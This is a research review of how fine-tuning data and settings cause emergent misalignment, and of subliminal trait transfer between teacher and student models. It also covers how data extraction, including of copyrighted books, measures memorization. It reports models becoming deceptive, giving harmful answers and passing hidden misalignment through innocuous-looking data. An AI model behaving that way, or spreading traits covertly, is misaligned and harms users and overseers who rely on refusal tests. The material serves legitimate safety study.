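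The measured size of the effect depends on the test. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that they had picked after seeing which ones gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the insecure-code copy scored 26.9% on a test of deception, against 50.0% for the secure-code copy. But it refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, against 99.0% for the secure-code copy, so a developer who tested only refusal would have found almost nothing wrong.

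### Model size and the seed

Schreiber and Goldstein trained secure-code and insecure-code copies of 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds in almost every case. Every run used LoRA for one pass over 5,400 examples, which took 43 updates. One test asked the copies to complete the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with text about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy's completion was about confronting the person with a gun.

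The table shows the gap in average alignment score, on a ten-point scale, between the secure and insecure copies of the five models with a significant effect. An asterisk marks a gap significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
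| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two of the 12 models show the effect with both seeds. This count slightly overstates the seed's influence, because the first Llama run narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) with a gap almost as large as one that was significant for Qwen3-235B. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. In three of the five models, they differ between seeds by about a point or more, and two seeds are too few to show how much more other runs might differ.

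There are also reasons to doubt the correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. It covers 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size the researchers estimated, and they acknowledge that the largest models may account for most of it. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.74, while DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is the same size but has had no post-training, had an average gap of 1.82. The researchers also used a scaling rule to set each model's learning rate, so the larger models may have differed from the smaller ones in learning rate as well as size. All the scores came from one grading model, and the second grader agreed with it only moderately.

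### Stopping early and lowering the learning rate

Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every few steps. For each of the seven combinations of model and seed that ended up misaligned, they found the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code copy was not significantly worse than the secure-code copy. By then, the model had acquired on average 93% of the insecure-coding skill it would have at the end of training. The figure was at least 90% in five cases, and 87% and 75% in the other two. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned its task.

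This helps a developer who can test checkpoints during the run, but it doesn't provide a stopping point that can be set before training. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A rule to stop at step 24 would have worked for the first run but produced a misaligned model in the second. The definition of "safe" is also lenient, since a test that finds no significant difference may have missed a small one.

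Early stopping may also hide misalignment in some models. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models standing instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. Under several of these, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained copy's 52% to 53% and well above the secure-code copy's 21% to 27%. DeepSeek-V3.1 fared better. When told to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure-code copy and 74% for the fully trained one.

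OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give customers intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. The alignment gap fell 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. They tried only one lower rate. A much lower learning rate also moves the weights less in total, so the result doesn't separate the effect of smaller steps from that of stopping early.

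In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether the learning-rate schedule affects alignment apart from its effect on training loss. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules, some decaying smoothly and others restarting or cycling up and down. Then they searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. Such a pair would suggest that the schedule had led the model to a different and safer solution. The differences they found were small and shrank as they added test questions. Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment rose as training loss fell. In their setting, then, the schedule seems to affect alignment mainly by changing how closely the model fits the data. Final training loss would be a better predictor than the schedule,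 but a forecaster can't know it before the run.

Misalignment tracks the training loss in these experiments, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments it appears only after most of the learning. The datasets probably explain much of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned their 12 models on reckless medical advice, which is much closer than code to their test questions about safety and harm, and all 12 became significantly misaligned. The last safe checkpoint came on average after only 39% of the fall in training loss, and never after 90% or more. Early stopping therefore works well when the harmful skill is very different from the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

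### The content of the fine-tuning data

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the dataset matters when the settings stay the same. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four kinds of subtly harmful answers, and on harmless answers of the same kinds. They then repeated the harmful runs with various defences, two of which appear below. Each figure is the percentage of misaligned but coherent answers to general questions from a single run.

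| Fine-tuning data | Harmless answers | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, with penalty | Harmful answers, with 5% safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 0.3 | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 0.0 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 0.1 | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Fine-tuning on harmful legal advice caused about six times as much misalignment as fine-tuning on insecure code in the same model with the same settings. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore become broadly misaligned, so the apparent threshold of about 200 billion parameters in Schreiber and Goldstein's work applies at most to insecure code.

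The fourth column changes only the training procedure, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the original model. This removes about 90% of the misalignment, but it can also interfere with learning. When the researchers tried to teach the model algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, it learned almost nothing with the penalty and scored 30% to 38% without it. The last column adds ordinary harmless examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much less well than an aligned model did. These examples did not prevent the model from learning the swapped algebra. Both the data and the procedure can therefore change the outcome by a factor of ten or more, so a forecast that ignored either could be badly wrong.

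A short description of a dataset may also leave out the features that matter. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built twelve harmful datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one dataset at a time and tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring would probably give harmful tutoring about sport too, but its summaries would be less affected. A dataset's task is therefore more useful than its topic for predicting where misalignment will appear.

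Askin and colleagues also found that pretraining affected how far misalignment spread in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answer patterns, and they arbitrarily labelled one misaligned. On the hardest task, raising that pattern's share of the pretraining data from about a third to 100% increased the later spread of misalignment across topics from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made almost no difference. If language models behave similarly, the fine-tuning recipe alone won't be enough to predict the spread.

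The length of the answers in the fine-tuning data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to undo most of the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is.

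That conclusion is rather broad for an experiment with one model, and the experiment did reproduce the original effect. Its length result mainly undermines claims about how quickly and permanently safe data can reverse that effect. Askin and colleagues found that retraining on aligned data from almost any cell of their grid brought misalignment close to zero, but they measured the outcome rather than the speed, so the two results are compatible.

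### Longer training against a defence

A defence can also work for a short run and fail in a longer one. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features, to identify 20 features in one middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Strengthening these features made the model more misaligned, and doing the reverse made it less misaligned. During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, they penalized any movement of these features in the harmful direction. After one epoch, a strong penalty cut misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were incoherent. When they also froze the layers after the penalized one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little loss of coherence.

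Misalignment gradually returned with further epochs on the same data, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so a workaround learned in those layers can't fully explain it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then found other features in the same layer of the newly misaligned model that could produce misalignment, and penalizing those as well kept the rate lower. Longer training probably produced misalignment through features that weren't among the first 20 penalized. Forecasts about a defence should therefore state the number of epochs, because finding no misalignment after one epoch is weak evidence about the same recipe run for five.

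### Safety loss in ordinary fine-tuning

Most customers fine-tune on harmless data, but Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even this can weaken safety training somewhat. The usual sign is that the model complies with more harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a different problem, since GPT-4o still refused nearly all harmful requests after training on insecure code.

The learning rate clearly affects how much safety a model loses during fine-tuning. *DataRx* (2026) compares two rates for fine-tuning Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on ordinary tasks. Raising the rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. The Mistral model, which started with the weakest safety training, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate. *DataRx* suggests that earlier work may have underestimated the risk by using low learning rates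 and models with stronger safety training. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) also reports that harmfulness after fine-tuning on selected benign examples depended on the learning rate and the batch size.

The higher rate also generally gave better accuracy on the new task, so a developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy alone will tend to choose a less safe setting. Watts and colleagues found the opposite effect in pretraining, where a higher rate reduced later forgetting, so the advice to use a low learning rate is sensible only for fine-tuning.

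### Subliminal learning

In all the experiments so far, a careful reader could at least have seen something harmful, or nothing at all, in the training text. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through text that has no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

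1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, by instructions or fine-tuning.
2. Ask the teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the teacher's answers.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

A student model fine-tuned on the outputs of a teacher that prefers owls names owls as its favourite animal more often than before, even if the researchers have filtered out any reference to owls. The same method can pass on misalignment. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when the two had independent starting weights.

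A simplified calculation shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and giving the teacher its trait moves its weights by a small amount δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

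ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the learning rate. The product of this change with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. So whatever the input is about, the step moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction, but not away from them. If the student has other starting weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer Jδ and the guarantee fails. The calculation covers only small steps, and it doesn't show that the student will move far enough to pick up the trait.

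Later experiments showed that this apparent requirement is a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models, including some from the *PolyPythias* collection, which let them vary the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They measured the probability that each student gave to the teacher's favourite animal and compared it with the probability given by control students, which were trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students exceeded every control and the typical increase among those that did.

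| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences also passed between models with different initial weights, but usually much more weakly. The pattern differed in OLMo, another family of open models, where the median increase was 9.6 points for the same model, 2.1 points when models shared only their initial weights and 3.4 points when they shared only their pretraining text. A forecaster can reasonably expect the strongest transfer between identical models, but can't yet say which other similarity matters most.

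Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends largely on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Both findings suggest that the information is in the data, but an ordinary reader would have no reason to notice it.

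Askin and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. One model can write the training text while another acts as the teacher, so they could measure the effects of text and teacher separately. They used two misaligned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries. The choice of teacher affected students' misalignment much more than the choice of text. Students of the medical teacher gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when trained on text from the medical model and 51.7% when trained on text from the sports model. For students of the sports teacher, the rates were 12.8% and 16.4%.

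The training prompts affected how much misalignment students picked up from a misaligned teacher. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, students fine-tuned on the teacher's filtered answers gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the training prompts were general and 26% when they were mathematics problems, compared with about 7% for the original model. With general prompts, the rate reached 67% when the student wrote all the training text itself and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the student's tokens. No one could have found the source of the misalignment by reading that text, because the teacher hadn't written any of it.

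These results are difficult to reconcile with the strong reading of James Betker's claim that only the dataset matters. His defenders could fairly count the teacher's probabilities as data, though "the dataset" would then include more than text. In the third row of the Pythia table, however, teacher and student had seen the same pretraining text in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights, yet the preference passed far less often, and more weakly, than it did between identical models. The effect of a dataset on a student can therefore depend on a random draw made before pretraining began, which weakens the defence that a student's starting weights are themselves the product of earlier data. The evidence for this dependence so far comes from animal preferences in small models, since Askin and colleagues always started the student from the same model as its misaligned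 teacher.

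## Memorization and extraction of training data

Models trained on the same text can reproduce very different amounts of it, even though memorization looks like the property for which Betker's claim should hold best. A model can't realistically recite someone's private letter unless the letter was in its training data, but model size, the number of passes over the data and the learning rate also seem to affect how much it memorizes. How much these factors matter depends on how researchers define memorization.

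### Three measures that can disagree

The standard test for extractable memorization, called discoverable extraction, usually prompts a model with the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether the next 50 tokens it generates match the passage exactly. The model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

Most products don't use greedy decoding. The software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The probability of producing the whole ending in one attempt is

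p = P(first token of the ending) × P(second token) × … × P(last token),

where each probability is conditional on all the correct text before that token. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Long endings have tiny probabilities unless the model is almost certain of every token. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%.

Counterfactual memorization measures what including the passage in the training data changed:

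(average log-probability of the passage in models trained with it) − (average log-probability in models trained without it).

This leaves out whatever a model could have predicted anyway, but an accurate estimate takes many training runs.

One passage from Hayes and colleagues' experiments shows how the measures can disagree. With greedy decoding, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got the first 36 tokens of the ending right. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so it produced a different one and never returned to the original text. By the standard test, the model hasn't memorized the passage. But with random sampling it has a 16.2% chance of producing the entire ending, so 14 attempts would have a more than 90% chance of producing it at least once. The counterfactual measure also depends on how likely a model that never saw the passage is to produce the ending. If that chance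 were 15%, perhaps because the passage is a standard legal notice, training on it would have raised the ending's log-probability by only 0.08. If the chance were one in a million, the increase would be 12.

The choice of measure can also change which model appears to memorize more. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 1B and the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B on 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, which both models were trained on. Pythia reproduced more of the emails with greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic extraction rate at every number of attempts.

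### Model size and repeated text

In 2022, Carlini and co-authors reported that each tenfold increase in model size, in the number of copies of a passage or in the length of the prompt added a roughly constant amount to the share of passages that a model reproduced. Later work has mostly confirmed that extraction increases with all three, but the log-linear relations have been less dependable.

On the Enron emails, the greedy extraction rate was 0.76% for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3% for the one with 2.8 billion and 3.07% for the one with 12 billion. A log-linear forecast from the two smaller models would have predicted about 2.1% for the largest, roughly a third too low. Greedy decoding also missed more in larger models. With unlimited attempts, the rate rose to 9.04% for the 2.8-billion model and 16.07% for the 12-billion model.

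*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), summarizes two 2022 studies of how repetition in training data affects memorization. Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data cut the number of memorized tokens that models generated by a factor of ten. Kandpal and colleagues found that models seldom reproduced text with few copies in the training data, and that the rate of reproduction rose more than proportionally with the number of copies. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on short web passages after removing every duplicate. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed training passages correctly about as often as unseen ones, so the correct completions were probably good guesses rather than memorized text.

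Repetition isn't strictly necessary for memorization, though. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia models had memorized although they occurred at most five times in the training data. They estimated how updates from other text affected these passages and heavily repeated ones. The updates tended to undo the memorization of heavily repeated passages, which suggests that the model needed the repeats to restore it. The rare passages were mostly unaffected. The researchers simulated the updates because the optimizer's internal state from the original run was not available.

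Repetition can even have the opposite effect under the counterfactual measure. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial language and tracked three strings with different frequencies. If a string counts as memorized once its loss falls below a fixed threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. Under the counterfactual measure the order reversed, because the model could also learn the frequent string's patterns from other strings.

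### What fits into a model

Morris and colleagues also estimated the most a model can store. They trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each token came from 2,048 equally likely options, so it carried 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

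Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, a combination that Morris and colleagues mention as typical of recent practice. Its capacity would be

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

That averages about 0.002 bits per training token. Suppose ordinary text contains 3 bits per token that a good model can't predict from general knowledge. Storing a 50-token ending then takes 150 bits, so the model has room for about 190 million endings. Together they would make up 0.06% of the training data, even if the model used all its capacity to store them.

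The capacity limit makes it impossible for the model to memorize most of the corpus but leaves plenty of room for any particular book, so it shouldn't reassure an author much. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters. At four characters per token, it would take up roughly 200,000 bits, so the model could hold about 140,000 books of that length.

The 3 bits per token are an assumption, and the capacity estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, 400 times smaller than the one in the example. Morris and colleagues tested a related forecast on larger models. They used only the model's capacity and the size of the dataset to predict how well an observer could tell from a passage's loss whether it was in the training data. In their setting, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect observer would score 1.

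| Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The forecasts are accurate near the ends of the range but miss by up to nine points in the middle, where the predicted curve is steepest. The formula predicts a score of 0.5 for models with a ratio of training tokens to parameters of 100 or more. The model in the example has a ratio of 1,875, so this test should fail on its average training passage, though it could still work on unusual ones.

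### Repeated passes over the data

A model trains on a passage ten times if the corpus contains ten copies and training makes one pass, or if the corpus contains one copy and training makes ten passes. In the first case, most of the other text is new, and the duplicated passage gets a larger share of the updates than a single copy would. Repeated passes instead repeat every passage equally often, and the model gradually runs out of new material to learn from.

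The best evidence on repeated passes comes from fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, fine-tuned Pythia models on student essays containing personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with invented patient identifiers. They measured how well an observer could distinguish secrets in the training data from similar secrets outside it. By this measure, memorization kept rising after validation loss reached its minimum, and levelled off only at around ten times that number of epochs. In one set of 35 comparisons, models gave secrets from the training data 2.6 times the probability of unseen ones at the validation minimum, and 112 times after longer training.

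Dataset size also had a large and regular effect. After a fixed amount of training, the ratio fell from about 5,500 with 20 job applicants to 2.7 with 2,198. Models also memorized less when they could work out the answer. If a simple rule connected a secret number to the rest of the document, the models learned the rule and had memorized almost nothing by the point of lowest validation loss.

Stopping training when validation loss is lowest is a sensible precaution, but it helps least with rare secrets. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 job applications asked for a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. When the researchers trained on those 20 alone, validation loss stopped improving after one epoch. When they trained on all 2,000, the ordinary applications kept improving it for about ten epochs. Stopping then suited most of the data but was too late for the 20 numbers,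 which the model memorized much more strongly than when it trained on those 20 applications alone.

The number of passes alone doesn't determine how much a model memorizes. In a similar mixture with medical cases as the rare examples, one run reached a ratio of more than 4,000 after 24 epochs, while another, with a low learning rate, stayed at chance through 129 epochs.

### Learning rate and architecture

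In their 2025 survey, Xiong and colleagues called the influence of training hyperparameters on memorization "poorly understood" and singled out learning rate and regularization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues have since varied the learning rate for several combinations of dataset, dataset size and model size, stopping each run at its own validation minimum. Their average memorization score increased with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series.

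Higher learning rates might increase memorization only because the model fits the training data more closely in the same number of epochs, so the researchers also compared runs at equal training loss. On the medical cases, higher rates still led to more memorization at every level of loss. Even when the training loss was close to zero, memorization scores at the lowest and highest rates differed by 0.3 to 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the learning rate affects memorization separately from how closely the model fits the training data.

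However, that gap comes from a score based on the probability the model assigns to each secret. Another score compares this probability with the one assigned by a model trained at the same learning rate on the other half of the data. Its expected value equals counterfactual memorization. On this score, the gap at equal training loss was only about 0.1 in the 160-million-parameter model and half that in the 70-million-parameter model. In the main comparison on medical cases, the probability score rose from about 0.3 to 0.8 with the learning rate, while the counterfactual score stayed near 0.65. Part of the effect may therefore come from higher learning rates making a model more confident about everything. A model that recites a patient's diagnosis would still harm that patient, but forecasters have to specify which measure they are predicting.

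The learning rate can also reverse the usual pattern of larger models memorizing more. On the essays, the largest model memorized the most when all models had the same learning rate and the least when its rate was lower. Researchers who lower the rate for larger models, as many training recipes do, could conclude that size protects against memorization. All these results come from fine-tuning, so they may not hold for the learning rate in pretraining.

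Architecture may also affect memorization. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Given the same opening text, these models reproduced substantially less personal information than conventional models, which write from left to right. This difference can be attributed to architecture only if the information appeared equally often in the training data of both kinds of model. How a user runs the model also matters. Luo and colleagues proved that filling in fewer blanks at a time can only raise the probability of exact reproduction, provided that the blanks are filled in a fixed order and more correct context never makes the right answer less likely.

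### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a given book a model had memorized. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They took a 100-token window starting every ten characters in each book and calculated the probability that the model, given the first half, would produce the second half exactly. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one second half whose probability was above a chosen threshold.

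The table compares a very famous book with a less famous one, for three models trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

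Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Someone who knew only this average would have badly underestimated how much the model had memorized of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. It had memorized almost all of both, and could generate the *Harry Potter* book almost in full. For most of the 200 books studied, less than 2% of the text was extractable at the researchers' minimum probability of 0.1%.

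Size alone couldn't have predicted these results either. The two Llama models differ in size by about 8%, but the newer one had memorized more than three times as much of *Harry Potter* at the 1% threshold and about ten times as much at the 50% threshold. Their training recipes differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap. On *Sandman Slim*, the smallest model had the highest coverage at the 50% threshold, though all the figures are tiny.

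Popular books probably appear elsewhere in the training data as excerpts, quotations and other copies, so you can't tell from a recipe that lists Books3 how often the model saw a given page. The researchers chose half of the 200 books at random and the other half partly to include popular titles, so the results don't describe a typical book.

The researchers also checked that their method doesn't mistake lucky guesses for memorization. Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely quoted passages from the copyrighted book they tested, such as verses from the King James Bible. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published after its training, no endings except boilerplate and popular quotations had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵. These results make the high rates for *Harry Potter* very hard to explain without memorization.

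### Training that guarantees a limit

The settings above change how much a model tends to memorize, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular record. Differentially private training does. Before each update, the optimizer shrinks any large gradient from a single example to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise, which limits how much one example can affect the result. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes A,

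P(outcome in A, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in A, given D′) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Suppose one training example contains someone's random four-digit number, and an attacker uses the model to make a single guess. If the example had been left out, the guess would be right one time in 10,000. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, including the example can raise this to at most 7.4 times in 10,000. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 times in 10,000, which is hardly any protection. Duplicates weaken the guarantee because it covers one example at a time. If the number appears in four examples, training with ε = 2 gives it only the guarantee that ε = 8 would give a number that appears once.

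A developer who implements this correctly knows an upper bound on memorization before training starts, and the bound holds for every seed, dataset and architecture. Actual memorization could be much lower.

In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, differentially private training reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only by giving up most of the gains from fine-tuning. Their own method, which penalizes a model for giving a token more probability than a reference model trained on other data does, achieved a better trade-off. In the experiment with 20 secret numbers, it removed most of the memorization with almost no increase in loss. But it has no formal guarantee, and they haven't tested it against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

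### Forecasting which passages a model will memorize

Signs of memorization appear early in pretraining. Eichin and colleagues tracked 64 passages that the final 1-billion-parameter Pythia model could reproduce and 64 that it couldn't, with the same mix of rare and repeated passages in each group. Average loss on the two groups diverged within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, almost double the rate for the others. The model took longer to reproduce whole passages exactly, since a single wrong token counts as failure.

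At training step 10,000, a simple classifier using only the loss predicted with 84.4% accuracy which passages the final model would reproduce. Adding measures of how training updates affected each passage raised accuracy to 90.6%, and by step 40,000 it reached 96.1%. The loss predicted this less accurately in a larger model with 6.9 billion parameters, where accuracy at step 10,000 was 77.3% with the loss alone and 88.3% with the extra measures.

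These figures would be much worse on a real corpus, where most passages are not memorized. If 1% are memorized, and the classifier is right 90.6% of the time on both memorized and unmemorized passages, only about 9% of the passages it flags will be memorized. The classifier also needs a partly trained model, so someone who has only the training recipe can't use it.

Biderman and co-authors asked in 2023 whether small models or early checkpoints reveal what a large model will memorize. Xiong and colleagues describe the results as predictable scaling laws, while Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say memorization is only partly predictable in this way. The Enron figures suggest one reason for caution, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced about four times as many emails as the 1-billion-parameter one. Even if the larger model reproduced every email the smaller one did, the smaller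 model's output would reveal only about a quarter of the emails at risk.

Whether a passage counts as memorized is also partly random. Eichin and colleagues took their passages from Biderman's published lists but could not reproduce 10% to 20% of those they sampled, even with the same models and the same definition. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computers, which can change which token the model ranks first when two are nearly tied. Forecasting the probability of extraction would avoid some of this problem. The order of the data may add randomness too, because earlier work in Xiong and colleagues' survey found that models tend to forget passages from early in training unless they are repeated. Since the seed sets the order, two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds could memorize different passages.

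The total amount a model memorizes is easier to predict than whether it memorizes a particular passage, because errors about individual passages partly cancel out. A developer who knows the model size, the corpus size and the amount of duplication can make a useful rough estimate of the total, although the log-linear forecast for the Enron emails was off by a third. Training details are a poor predictor of whether a model will memorize one letter or one book, unless they include differential privacy with a small ε. Anyone who needs to know whether a model has memorized a particular document should test the finished model on it.

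## Whether small-scale results hold at frontier scale

Most of the controlled pretraining experiments described so far used models with fewer than a billion parameters. Developers of much larger models also rely on small ones, because they can usually afford to train the full-size model only once. They compare recipes by training small proxy models with scaled-down versions of them, and assume that the conclusions will carry over.

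Experiments on small models take far less compute. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, doubling a model's size quadruples the compute needed to train it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one training run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

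How much of a small-scale result must hold at full size depends on the decision. To forecast the full-size model's score, a developer needs a formula relating score to size that still holds at the larger size. To choose among ten datasets, the developer only needs their ranking to stay the same, however the scores change. For a decision about a single change to the recipe, the effect only has to keep its sign, although it could still shrink until the change isn't worth making.

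### Extrapolating the loss

Values are easiest to forecast for average loss. The usual scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If the developer always divides the compute C between parameters and tokens in the best way, this reduces to L(C) = E + K/C^γ.

Suppose three proxy runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.60, 3.30 and 3.06 (these numbers are invented). The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.24, so the second improvement is 0.8 times the first. A power law keeps that ratio constant, so the next two improvements would be 0.19 and 0.15, which gives a loss of about 2.71 at 10,000 units. All the improvements after the third run would add up to 0.96, so E, the loss that the curve approaches as compute grows,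 is 2.10.

Suppose the third loss had been 3.07, perhaps because that run had a slightly worse learning rate. The forecast for 10,000 units becomes 2.76 and E becomes 2.31. The error of 0.01 is not much more than the spread between seeds reported earlier for a 300-million-parameter model, but it shifts the forecast by more than four times as much and E by about twenty times as much. Under the original formula, a developer could reach 2.76 with about half that compute.

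Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem in real fits. They fitted the law to several different samples of runs with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied so much that their predictions for larger models differed. The uncertainty in E affected a comparison of two transformer designs, one with normalization layers (layers that keep the network's internal numbers in a steady range) before each block and one with them after. Placing them before the block worked better over the range of sizes tested. The fitted laws predicted that placing them after would eventually work better if each design had its own value of E, but not if both shared one value.

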